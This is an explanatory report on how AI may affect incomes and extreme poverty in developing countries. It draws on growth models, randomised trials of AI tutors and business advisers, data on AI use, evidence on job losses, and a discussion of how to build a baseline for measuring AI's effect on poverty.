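A poor country's cost disadvantage is its ratio of machine costs to labour costs, divided by the same ratio in a rich country. If the disadvantage is tenfold, a machine that has just begun to pay for itself in the rich country is still ten times too expensive in the poor one. If machine costs halve every three years, it will pay for itself there about ten years later (3 × log₂(10) ≈ 9.97). With a hundredfold disadvantage, the lag would be about twenty years.

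The comparison uses labour costs per unit of work. A Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of a Seattle accountant's wage but handle fewer accounts, so the cost per account differs by much less than thirtyfold. Proenca can't measure the cost disadvantage directly. The ten-year figure is based mainly on how late computers and mobile phones reached poor countries, with a few years added for lighter use. Proenca considers 15 or 20 years quite possible.

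By year 25, both paths have the full growth boost of 16 percentage points a year. The late adopter has missed ten years of that boost, so its income is lower by a factor of e^(0.16 × 10), or about 4.95.

#### What the shortfall means for poverty

Under Proenca's central assumptions, average income in developing countries outside China would rise from $4,200 a year to about $7,800 after 25 years without a boost from AI. It would reach about $22,000 if the boost came after a ten-year delay, and about $108,000 if it came immediately.

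The bell-curve formula gives a rough idea of the effect on extreme poverty. For a country with an average income of $4.00 a day and a Gini index that stays at 0.4, it gives the following poverty rates.

| | No AI boost | Boost ten years late | Immediate boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| After 10 years | 36% | 36% | 21% |
| After 25 years | 19% | 1% | 0% |

The delay keeps many people in extreme poverty for years longer than necessary, but even a late boost nearly ends extreme poverty. In this model, AI widens the gap without making anyone poorer.

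That result is too hopeful for the countries where most extremely poor people live. Proenca assumes that developing countries' incomes would grow by 2.5 per cent a year without AI, but notes that income per person in sub-Saharan Africa fell by about 0.3 per cent a year between 2016 and 2024. If that decline continued, incomes there would be 3 per cent lower when the boost arrived. The outflow of savings that Alonso and colleagues predict would reduce them further. The table also assumes that everyone's income grows at the same rate, which is unlikely if a few people own the machines.

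#### The 18 per cent

Proenca takes the growth rate of 18 per cent from a 2024 paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh about a fully automated economy. In their calculation, $2 of machinery produces $1 of output a year, a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, and people invest 56 per cent of output. Growth is then 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18 per cent. If people invested 25 per cent, which is closer to present rates, growth would be only 2.5 per cent. In the model, people choose to invest so much because the return is high. Proenca calls the figure a benchmark for this scenario, not a forecast.

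Proenca's formula shows how quickly the gap shrinks if machines do less.

| Share of today's human tasks automated by year 15 | Growth in rich economies by then | Income with immediate adoption ÷ income with a ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 4.95 |
| Three-quarters | 12.1% | 2.7 |
| Half | 7.7% | 1.8 |

Full automation includes physical work such as cooking and construction. Proenca concedes that the argument matters much less if robots can't do most of this work, because poor countries could then specialise in physical goods and sell them to the rich. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, doubt that automation would lead to runaway growth. They argue that "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly, would hold back the rest of the economy. But growth could also exceed 18 per cent, because it could accelerate without limit if AI speeds up research.

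#### Whether poor countries follow the same path

Another weak point is the assumption that poorer economies eventually complete the same curve. In response to a draft, Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, objected that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies, including electricity. Proenca agrees that the assumption is probably too optimistic. A country that stopped halfway would have a permanent shortfall as well as a late start.

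AI might also shorten the lag. If a Nigerian chemical plant lacks engineers, a model that can answer its technicians' questions could remove the obstacle. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an IMF working paper, Imam and Temple (2026) leave open whether AI will mostly help skilled workers and capable firms or make new technology cheaper to adopt for everyone else. They advise countries with low levels of human capital to invest in people's ability to learn and adapt, since access to AI may not be enough. Proenca hopes that AI will shorten the lag but doubts that it can outweigh expensive machines and low wages.

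#### After the takeoff

Proenca's calculation stops at year 25, when the gap stops widening, and describes four ways the story could continue:

- **Plateau:** Growth stays high everywhere, and late adopters' incomes remain about a fifth of what they could have been.
- **Fade:** Growth in the rich countries slows again. Poorer ones are still receiving their boost, so they catch up.
- **Singularity:** Growth keeps accelerating and the gap keeps widening. Countries that are ahead might use their power to make the advantage permanent, or goods might become so abundant that income matters little.
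- **Convergence:** Poorer countries grow faster than rich ones while growth stays high, and the gap closes.

Poor countries would catch up with rich ones only if growth came mainly from ideas they could copy for free. Machines belong to someone and have to be bought and shipped. Proenca expects machines to produce most of the gains during the takeoff, and so doesn't assume the gap will close by itself.

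### Smaller forecasts

Most economists expect much less from AI. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, used an IMF model of the world economy with trade and investment between regions. They start with a productivity boost for a benchmark country and scale it for each region:

*regional boost = benchmark boost × relative exposure × relative preparedness × access*

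Exposure is the share of jobs that AI could affect, and preparedness combines digital networks, skills, innovation and regulation. A country with half the benchmark's exposure and half its preparedness would get a quarter of its productivity boost. Access is 1 when nothing restricts a region's use of AI technology.

After ten years, output in low-income countries is 2.7 per cent higher than without AI in the optimistic case and 0.9 per cent higher in the cautious one. The corresponding gains in the United States are 5.4 and 1.8 per cent. Both gain on average, but the gap between them widens slightly. If, without AI, American income per person would have been 15 times that of a low-income country, it would be about 15.4 times in the optimistic case. If export controls or shortages halved the productivity boost in poorer countries, the American gain would be more than three times theirs. The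 World Trade Organization's modelling in 2025 also found modest and uneven gains for lower-income countries.

Using similar methods, *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's output over ten years if adoption is high, but only 0.4 per cent under present conditions. The lower estimate includes a productivity gain of 0.2 per cent, which Schindler described to Reuters as "a rounding error", according to Bonik Barta's *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa’s economy 4 percent if power, internet improve*.

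The bell-curve formula implies that if the extra 4 per cent reached every household equally, the region's extreme poverty rate would fall by about 2 percentage points, or roughly 25 million people. Recent revisions to the world poverty count have been about as large.

These estimates differ from Proenca's mainly because they assume that AI does far fewer tasks. Cerutti and colleagues discuss two ten-year forecasts. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to take over 4.6 per cent of tasks profitably in the United States and raise productivity by about 0.7 per cent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assume a share of 30 per cent in developed countries and get a gain of 6.8 per cent. Proenca assumes that machines take over all tasks within 15 years. The lower assumptions draw on studies of AI published by 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Proenca cites measurements by the evaluation group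 METR in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Getting farms, factories and government offices to use AI is slower.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists, AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records what would happen if AI progressed so rapidly that it surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave that scenario a 14 per cent chance. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that, if it happened, economists' median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 3.5 per cent a year and AI experts' was 5.3 per cent. In Proenca's formula, at those growth rates, immediate adoption would make incomes only about 1.2 or 1.4 times as high as adoption ten years later. The forecasters and Proenca imagine similarly capable machines,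 so they disagree mostly about how far those machines would change the economy.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that, under rapid AI progress, growth in 2050 would be at least 10 per cent in advanced economies, and the same chance that it would be at least 11 per cent in developing economies. These figures are for total output, and population grows faster in many developing countries, so a one-point lead might not narrow the gap in income per person.

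### Export jobs and low wages

Some of the same experts feared that AI would keep workers from moving into more productive jobs, the usual way out of poverty. *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes this case in detail. A garment worker who earns $3 a day can compete with an American who earns $150, even after shipping costs. Poor countries that used this advantage earned money to invest, and their workers learned skills that they took to other firms. If machines do the sewing, low wages become less of an advantage and the cost of buying machines matters more.

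Offshore services are at more immediate risk, because a chatbot needs no factory and costs little to run. Kenya hopes to attract a million outsourcing jobs over five years, in work such as call centres, content moderation and data labelling. AI Frontiers reports predictions that India will lose perhaps half a million outsourcing jobs over three years and that Bangladesh could lose up to 60 per cent of its garment jobs in 15 years. According to the commentary, it is too early for firm evidence of AI's effect on manufacturing.

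The main reply is that robots cost more than the workers they would replace where wages are very low. In an example from Coefficient Giving, a robot that replaces one worker costs an employer $50,000 a year in total. It would save money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but lose $48,000 a year in Lilongwe, Malawi's capital, where the worker costs $2,000. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would match the Malawian worker's in about 14 years.

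Low wages protect work for local customers longer than work for export. An exporter in Lilongwe competes with robots in Seattle as well as robots at home. Suppose shipping and delays add $3,000 a year to the cost of each worker's output. The Seattle robot's cost then has to fall only to $5,000 a year, which takes about ten years. A Malawian shop or building firm would have to run the robot locally. If expensive loans and unreliable power doubled the robot's cost there, it would take about 17 years to fall to $2,000, or about seven years longer.

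Trade could also help poor countries. Proenca expects rich economies to buy more of the minerals and energy that automation needs, and more holidays, but not more clothing from Ethiopia. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that AI will reduce the use of natural resources. Both could be right, because a copper exporter and an oil exporter may face opposite changes in demand.

Few extremely poor people work in call centres or export factories, so the first job losses from AI would mostly hit people who are better off. The poorest would feel the effects indirectly, through lower demand for farm labour and less money from relatives. Wages earned abroad probably contributed a lot to Nepal's fall in poverty. Robots that could build houses in the Gulf would threaten that income even if employers in Nepal didn't use them.

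## What trials and usage data show so far

Economic models of AI depend on assumptions about how many people in poor countries will use it and what they will gain. Researchers can now check some of those assumptions against randomised trials of AI tutors and advisers, country-by-country estimates of chatbot use, and data on job advertisements since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Most of this work measures test scores, usage or hiring. Only one of the chatbot trials below measured earnings, and it did so over about six months. None of this work measures household consumption, which is the basis for most poverty counts in poor countries.

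### Trials of chatbots

Three trials gave people a chatbot and compared them with others who lost a lottery for it.

| | Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 schools | First-year senior secondary pupils at nine schools in Benin City | 640 small-business owners |
| Tool | Google's Gemini in half of maths lessons | Microsoft Copilot in after-school English sessions | A business adviser on WhatsApp, built on GPT-4 |
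| Comparison group | Ordinary maths lessons | No after-school sessions | A standard business guide |
| Period | Eight weeks, late 2025 | Six weeks, mid-2024 | May to November 2023 |
| Outcome | Maths test | Test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI | Revenue and profit |
| Average effect | 0.26 standard deviations | 0.31 standard deviations, or 0.23 for English alone | None detected |

#### Tutoring

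A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. In Sierra Leone, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the year group to about the 60th percentile. According to Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), pupils worked in pairs on a shared device while their teacher set the task and led a discussion afterwards. Teachers in both groups received the same training, and the Gemini sessions replaced ordinary lessons, so extra teaching time can't explain the gain. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

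The estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments, lists only 1,423 pupils in the balanced panel, about a fifth fewer than enrolled. Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning. This implies that pupils in poor countries typically gain only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year, so even a modest effect looks large in years of learning.

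Google and Fab AI also report a gain of 0.38 for pupils who completed the planned 12 hours. They appear to have attributed the whole improvement to the 69 per cent who reached 12 hours, as if the others had learned nothing from fewer hours. Their estimate of 0.016 per hour implies a gain of about 0.19 after 12 hours.

Pupils who scored higher on the first test gained more from Gemini. The effect rose by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in first-test score, so a pupil one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45, and a pupil one standard deviation below it would gain about 0.06. Teachers said that some pupils struggled with reading and with the devices.

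In Nigeria, every group improved, but the gains were also larger for stronger and better-off pupils, and girls gained more than boys. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) compared pupils who attended up to twelve 90-minute sessions with pupils who attended none. The chatbot pupils had up to 18 more hours of supervised English, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the extra time. The gains extended beyond the material in the sessions, as pupils who won the lottery scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the ordinary end-of-year English exam, which covered the whole year's syllabus.

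De Simone and colleagues estimate that a full school year of such sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. They assume that every further day adds as much as each of the first twelve, which is unlikely because pupils tire of a programme and the easiest gains come early. They also cite a trial in Türkiye in which chatbots harmed later learning when pupils relied on them too heavily. A version with prompts designed to protect learning did better.

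Neither tutoring trial measured income, and the pupils won't earn much for years. A 13-year-old in the Sierra Leone trial will turn 20 in 2032. If the gain lasted, and each extra year of learning added 8 per cent to earnings, an adult who would have earned $2.70 a day would earn about $3.00. But the researchers tested the pupils only at the end of the eight weeks, so nobody knows whether the gain lasts. The pupils would also need to find work that pays more for mathematical skill.

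#### Business advice

The Kenyan trial is the closest of the three to a test of AI's effect on poverty, because a small trader's profit is usually the family's income. The owners ran food stalls, farms, car washes and similar businesses, and 80 per cent had never used generative AI, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the AI adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent.

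The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The World Bank explains that weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions even when these didn't suit their business, whereas stronger owners pressed the chatbot for advice about their own circumstances. If a weaker trader's profit of $6.40 a day supported two people, a 10 per cent fall would reduce each person's share from $3.20 to $2.88, below the extreme poverty line. The size of the difference between the groups is uncertain because it comes from comparing subgroups of a fairly small sample. Newer models might give better advice than GPT-4 did in 2023, but owners would still have to choose which advice to follow.

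### Advice for farmers

Most extremely poor people live in rural areas, where expert advice is scarce. In Nigeria, one government adviser may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers, while the United Nations' guideline is one for every 500 to 2,000 rural people. The World Bank puts the cost of in-person advice at $30 to $35 per farmer each year. Phone advice can cost as little as $0.15.

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Odisha, where a government phone advice service now reaches more than 7 million farmers. A randomised evaluation of rice farmers found better farming practices, larger harvests and fewer severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. The service began in 2018 and added AI only later, so the result may reflect phone advice in general more than AI.

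The benefit to each farmer is also small. If the service costs $0.15 a year and returns 9 to 15 times as much, the gain is between $1.35 and $2.25 a year, while a person at the poverty line lives on about $1,095. Even with an adjustment for lower local prices, a scheme like this could be an excellent use of public money without changing the poverty rate.

Weather forecasts may matter more, because a farmer who knows when the rains will come can decide how much to plant before spending the money. In the state of Telangana, AI-generated forecasts led some smallholders to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others saved up to $560 net. These are the largest effects for particular groups, not averages, and the extra spending raises income only if the harvest is good.

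Some studies that didn't randomly choose who got an AI service report much larger gains. Farmers who used Virtual Agronomist, an AI service in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't, and early assessments found that their profits were several times higher than before they joined. The World Bank warns that farmers who sign up may already be more skilled, or have more money for fertiliser. Comparing profits before and after joining would also count the effects of good rain or high crop prices as effects of the service.

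Careful tests are also scarce in health care. In a randomised trial at 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more and sought care more often. But the World Bank finds that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

### Estimating which jobs AI could do

The World Bank uses exposure scores to estimate that AI could automate 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. To produce these scores, researchers break each occupation into tasks, using a standard list such as the American O*NET database. Human experts or a language model then judge to what extent AI could do each task, and the researchers combine these judgements into a score for the occupation. In one well-known version, they judge whether a language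 model could help someone do the task equally well in less than half the time. The researchers then count how many people in each country hold each job.

Suppose a payroll clerk's four main tasks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 out of 1 for exposure to AI, an average of 0.75, while a farmer's tasks average 0.1. A country where 3 per cent of workers are clerks has a highly exposed share of 3 per cent, and one where 12 per cent are clerks has a share of 12 per cent, even though each occupation has the same score in both countries. Most of the gap in this share between rich and poor countries therefore reflects the jobs people do, and none of it measures how much they use AI.

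In the World Bank's version, a high score suggests that AI could automate a job, and a medium score suggests that it could make the worker more productive. The World Bank (2026) estimates that 16.2 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries could benefit, close to the 18.7 per cent in high-income countries. The Bank is optimistic largely because, for every job at risk of automation, about 3.6 jobs could become more productive in the poorer group, compared with only 1.3 in the richer one.

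A job exposed to AI won't necessarily be lost. The World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*, which covers 25 countries with 3.5 billion people, notes that AI may take over a task, help a worker do it faster or change the mix of tasks in the job. It also finds that a lack of electricity and internet access reduces exposure further, particularly in low-income countries. A chatbot can't easily replace or help a payroll clerk whose office often loses power.

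Different measures of jobs' exposure to AI mostly agree, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.91. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent, because researchers build them in similar ways, often from the same task lists. The scores also describe today's jobs and AI as it was at the time of scoring.

### Who uses AI, and for what

People in middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But by April 2025 nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used it, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. Internet users in high-income countries were about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, but jobs in high-income countries were only about three times as likely to be exposed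 to AI. Differences in the jobs people do therefore explain only a small part of the gap in use.

These percentages also cover only internet users, so in a low-income country where a third of people are online, a rate of 0.7 per cent means about one person in 430 uses ChatGPT.

Other sources show the same ranking. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* measures each country's use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude relative to its working-age population. Only high-income countries score above the expected value of 1, with an average of 2.02. Microsoft's May 2026 figures show a widening gap between rich and poor countries, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Microsoft relies mainly on data from Windows computers and its own products, so it probably misses many people in poor countries who go online only by phone. The World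 Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that, across several platforms, fewer than 10 per cent of working-age people use AI in most sub-Saharan African countries.

Small firms look more advanced in their use of AI. In a World Bank survey of India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about a fifth of firms with 5 to 19 workers had recently used an AI chatbot, close to the US share of a quarter. But the survey covers only registered firms with at least five employees, and more than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

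#### Putting a value on the time saved

Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper, used records of Claude conversations to estimate what AI is worth to each country. Anthropic publishes samples of a million conversations at a time, with each one matched to an occupational task. The calculation is

*value = conversations × hours saved per conversation × local hourly wage*

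Changing existing software takes a programmer an estimated 3.54 hours without AI and about 18 minutes with it, a saving of 3.24 hours. That time is worth about $165 at the American wage of $50.89 an hour, and about $16 in a country where programmers earn $5 an hour. Using AI to answer a customer's question saves only about 17 minutes.

Fan and Nguyen estimate that AI saves time worth $2.7 trillion a year across 86 countries, or 3.4 per cent of GDP. The savings are 4.2 per cent of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6 per cent in middle-income countries and 0.1 per cent in low-income countries. The main reason for the difference is that few people in poor countries use AI, and those who do work in a narrow range of jobs. Lower wages can't explain most of it, because poor countries also have lower GDP.

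Fan and Nguyen measure that narrowness with an index similar to the Gini. It is 0 if each occupation's share of the time saved matches its share of employment, and approaches 1 if only the best-paid occupations benefit. The index is 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania, where fewer than 5 per cent of workers have professional jobs. It fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. AI use is therefore spreading to lower-paid work, though in Tanzania it has hardly begun to reach farmers.

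The totals are rough. They rely on Claude's estimates of how long each task takes, because nobody timed the workers. Fan and Nguyen also guessed Claude's share of all AI use, and other plausible guesses give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. They assume that each country's share of all AI conversations equals its share of Claude conversations, which understates the gains of any country where people mostly use other AI systems.

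Time saved is also not the same as output. If an accountant in Dar es Salaam finishes a report two hours early and has no other clients, the accountant gains two hours of free time, but Tanzania's GDP does not change.

### Call centres and freelance work

Office work for foreign clients has been an important source of growth in countries such as India and the Philippines. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services together accounted for 2 per cent of jobs but 19 per cent of growth between 2006 and 2019.

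The evidence on call centres is mixed. In a study that Fan and Nguyen cite, an AI assistant raised customer-service agents' productivity by 15 per cent, and the least experienced gained most. With that gain, 87 agents can do the work of 100. All 100 keep their jobs only if their employer wins more business, but clients may prefer to have a chatbot answer the calls.

Indian employers seem to be hiring fewer office workers. The World Bank reports that generative AI reduced monthly job advertisements in South Asia by about 20 per cent in the white-collar occupations where AI can most easily replace people. Entry-level workers in India were affected most. Across all jobs, South Asian advertisements fell by only 1.6 per cent, with a larger fall at firms with foreign owners or customers. A study of 84 economies found a strong effect in high-income countries and a small, statistically insignificant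 one elsewhere.

Job advertisements give an early signal of hiring but are a poor measure of employment, because a firm can stop recruiting and keep all its staff. Interest rates also rose sharply around the time ChatGPT appeared, which slowed hiring at technology firms and their suppliers. The studies try to isolate AI's effect by comparing more and less exposed occupations, but the most exposed, such as programming, were also sensitive to the slump in technology spending.

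Freelancers have less protection than employees, since a client can simply stop ordering. One large online platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, with the largest falls in occupations that AI can easily replace. Some of that decline may reflect clients moving to a competitor. Other studies of outsourcing find no effect, or a rise as AI makes the workers more productive.

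AI can now do far more freelance work than it could in 2025. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 in *Remote Labor Index*, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for two other leading models.

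In 2025 agents could complete almost none of the index's projects alone, so if AI caused the 39 per cent fall, clients were probably using chatbots to do simple jobs themselves that they would once have sent abroad, such as translating a page or drafting an advertisement. Any effect of the much more capable 2026 models would then come on top of that loss, and the 2025 figures would be little help in predicting what will happen to freelancers in Nairobi or Manila.

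The index also suggests that the 4.5 per cent estimate is a minimum for office work. It provides no evidence about farming, building or selling vegetables, which is how most poor people earn their living.

### Assessing the "in a decade" claim

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that AI could let developing countries do "in a decade" what might otherwise take a century. Its reasoning is that training enough doctors, teachers and farm advisers takes generations, while AI can make some of their knowledge available on a phone much sooner. This is a reasonable claim about access to knowledge, and the tutoring trials give it some support.

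It is not a claim about incomes, and the Bank's own growth estimates don't support reading it as one. In the Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing economies from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year during the 2020s. Ten years at the higher rate produce as much growth as about twelve years at the lower one.

The Bank attaches conditions to the claim. Governments must quickly close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. These gaps are widest where extreme poverty is concentrated:

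- **Power and connectivity:** In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 per cent of rural schools have no regular electricity and 68 per cent have no consistent internet connection.
- **Skills:** In the same region, 89 per cent of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text.
- **Institutions:** Only one of the world's 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026. Publishing a strategy is also much easier than carrying one out.

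Meeting the conditions is a large part of development itself. A country that had connected every school and taught every child to read would already have done much of the century's development work. AI can't lay the cables that connect the schools. The World Bank partly concedes this when it warns that without these foundations, AI's effect on productivity and growth "will be slow to materialize".

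Some AI tools need very little infrastructure, which is the best answer to this objection. Farmers can get spoken advice in their own language on a basic phone, and the tutor Rori in Ghana works by text message on weak networks. The Nigerian trial continued despite power cuts and lost connections, although the schools chosen for it already had computer labs.

Institutions may be harder to work around, because someone has to notice when a tool fails. In Nigeria, a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. In Bangladesh, a system that used mobile phone records to find poor households for cash transfers was less accurate than traditional methods, so a government that adopted it without checking would have sent money to the wrong families.

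### From pilots to poverty figures

A successful pilot can have little effect when a government extends it to a whole country. In a trial by Google and Fab AI, where teachers were trained and devices supplied, 69 per cent of pupils completed the full 12 hours. Google and Fab AI note that only about 5 per cent of people typically take up a new tool voluntarily. If 5 per cent of a country's pupils each gained 0.38 standard deviations, the national average would rise by only 0.02.

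A trial can also miss losses to people outside it. If the AI adviser helps a Kenyan shopkeeper sell 15 per cent more, some of the extra customers may come from the shop next door. Gains from better farm advice are similarly limited, because larger harvests across a district lower the price of the crop.

Poverty surveys would record any national effect of AI late. Suppose a government introduces an AI farm adviser nationwide in 2028, and one rural household in ten uses it and consumes 10 per cent more as a result. Average rural consumption rises by 1 per cent. If the next household survey takes place in 2031 and the results appear a year later, analysts in 2032 will have to separate that 1 per cent from the effects of changes in weather, prices and wages since 2028.

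## Choosing what to compare AI's effects against

In 2032 analysts could count the rural poor reasonably well, but they would have to guess how many people would have been poor without the AI adviser. The same is true of AI as a whole. Its effect on extreme poverty is the observed rate minus the rate in a world without AI. If analysts use an old trend for the second term, they get

*estimated effect = true effect + (poverty without AI − trend)*

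Any error in the baseline trend causes an equal error in the estimated effect of AI. If 9 per cent of people are extremely poor in some future year, and 12 per cent would have been without AI, then AI has lowered the rate by 3 percentage points. An analyst whose trend gives 5 per cent for that year will instead report that AI raised it by 4 points.

### When a trend equals the world without AI

Unless errors happen to cancel out, a trend gives the right baseline only under these conditions:

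- Both terms measure poverty in the same way.
- The causes of the past decline would have kept working, at the same strength, if nobody had developed AI.
- Future poverty rates and circumstances fall within the range of the years that produced the trend.

Using the same poverty measure on both sides of a comparison is mostly bookkeeping, but failing to do so can cause large errors. The World Bank's June 2025 revision raised the estimated poverty rate for 2022 by 1.5 percentage points, which is more than many plausible effects of AI. The Bank still publishes a series based on the earlier price data, so analysts can calculate both sides from the same data.

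AI could also change the World Bank's international poverty line, which is based on the median national line of low-income countries. Our World in Data notes that governments commonly raise their lines as incomes grow, so if AI made these countries richer, the next revision might count more people as poor. It might instead count fewer, because countries that grew fast would leave the low-income group and the median would come from the poorer countries that remained. An analyst in 2050 should keep using $3.00 a day at 2021 prices, even if the Bank has adopted a different line by then.

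The condition about range matters because different curves can fit the same years and then diverge. The World Bank's *Poverty rates at international poverty lines Part 2*, a table of survey results, gives a world rate of 37.3 per cent in 1999, 33.8 in 2002 and 15.6 in 2013, which implies about 36 for 2000. A straight line from 2000 to 2013 comes within one percentage point of the actual rates for 2005, 2008 and 2010, while a curve that falls by a constant percentage each year misses them by two to three points. But the straight line reaches zero in about 2023, when the actual rate was 10.5 per cent. The Bank sensibly uses the constant-percentage curve for its 2000–13 trend, even though the straight line fits those years better.

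### Whether the old causes are still at work

The table splits the world poverty rate by region, using each region's share of the world's extremely poor people. In 2002, for example, extremely poor people in East Asia and the Pacific made up 13.2 per cent of the world's population.

| Extremely poor people in each region, as a percentage of world population | 2002 | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
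| East Asia and Pacific | 13.2 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| South Asia | 9.3 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 6.9 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Rest of the world | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| World | 33.8 | 15.6 | 10.5 |

East Asia accounted for more than half of the 18-point fall in the world extreme poverty rate between 2002 and 2013. If the region eliminated extreme poverty tomorrow, the world rate would fall by only 0.7 points. A baseline that extends the old trend therefore assumes that Africa will reduce poverty as East Asia did, but Africa's contribution to the world rate has risen since 2013.

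Some of the causes of past declines in poverty have weakened without AI, and AI may weaken or strengthen others. If clothing firms in Bangladesh stop hiring because robots can sew, the lost jobs are part of AI's effect, so the baseline should still include them. It should leave them out if the firms would have stopped hiring anyway. Anyone using the trend to forecast poverty in a world with AI has to account for both kinds of change.

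*What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development* (2026), by Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charitable funders, examines several of these causes. It sorts the obstacles to development into geography, institutions and trade, and assesses how AI would affect each. It concludes that AI helps most with problems of geography, such as tropical disease and poor harvests, and may make institutions and trade worse.

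#### Growth in the poorest economies

Extreme poverty has become concentrated in countries that are growing slowly or not at all. According to the World Bank, low-income countries had 23 per cent of the world's extremely poor people in 2013 and 44 per cent in 2023, although their share of world population rose only from about 8 to 9 per cent.

In June 2026 the World Bank forecast world growth of 2.5 per cent for the year, the weakest in nearly two decades outside a recession. Fortune (2026) reports that the immediate cause was a conflict in the Middle East that raised the average price of oil to $94 a barrel, 36 per cent more than in 2025. World poverty kept falling after similar jumps in oil prices in 2008 and 2011, but more of the poor then lived in fast-growing economies. If this shock does more damage, analysts who use the 2000–13 trend as a baseline would blame AI for poverty caused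 by expensive fuel.

AI could raise growth in these countries, but they are badly placed to produce AI themselves. The world's 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1 per cent of global data-centre capacity, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). That share is a better guide to where the profits will go than to who will have access, since a farmer in Malawi can use a model that runs in Virginia.

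#### Demand for low-wage labour

Factories were unusual because their productivity in poor countries tended to catch up with that of the richest countries, even where governments were weak. Rethink Priorities notes that between 1990 and 2018 this catch-up was concentrated in a few registered firms and brought few wider gains. Factories were therefore already becoming a narrower route out of poverty before AI.

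AI may further narrow poor countries' opportunities to grow through exports. Rethink Priorities borrows Daron Acemoglu's idea of "so-so automation", in which machines are good enough to replace workers but not productive enough to create much new demand for labor. If rich countries automate in this way, their firms lose their reason to move production abroad, and their people don't become rich enough to buy much more from poor countries.

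The losses from AI may also come before the gains. A joint study by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, reported in Dawn, finds that workers in developing countries whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, while many of those whose work it could improve lack a reliable internet connection. A survey taken two years after AI arrives could therefore show harm in a country that would benefit over ten years.

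#### Health and farming

Rethink Priorities estimates that neglected tropical diseases account for about 12 per cent of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1 per cent of research spending. AI that makes drug discovery cheaper could help, though companies would still have little reason to develop drugs for people who can't pay. Rethink Priorities also reports that text-message weather services have raised crop yields in sub-Saharan Africa by up to 66 per cent, but that is the top of a range, and a typical farmer would gain less.

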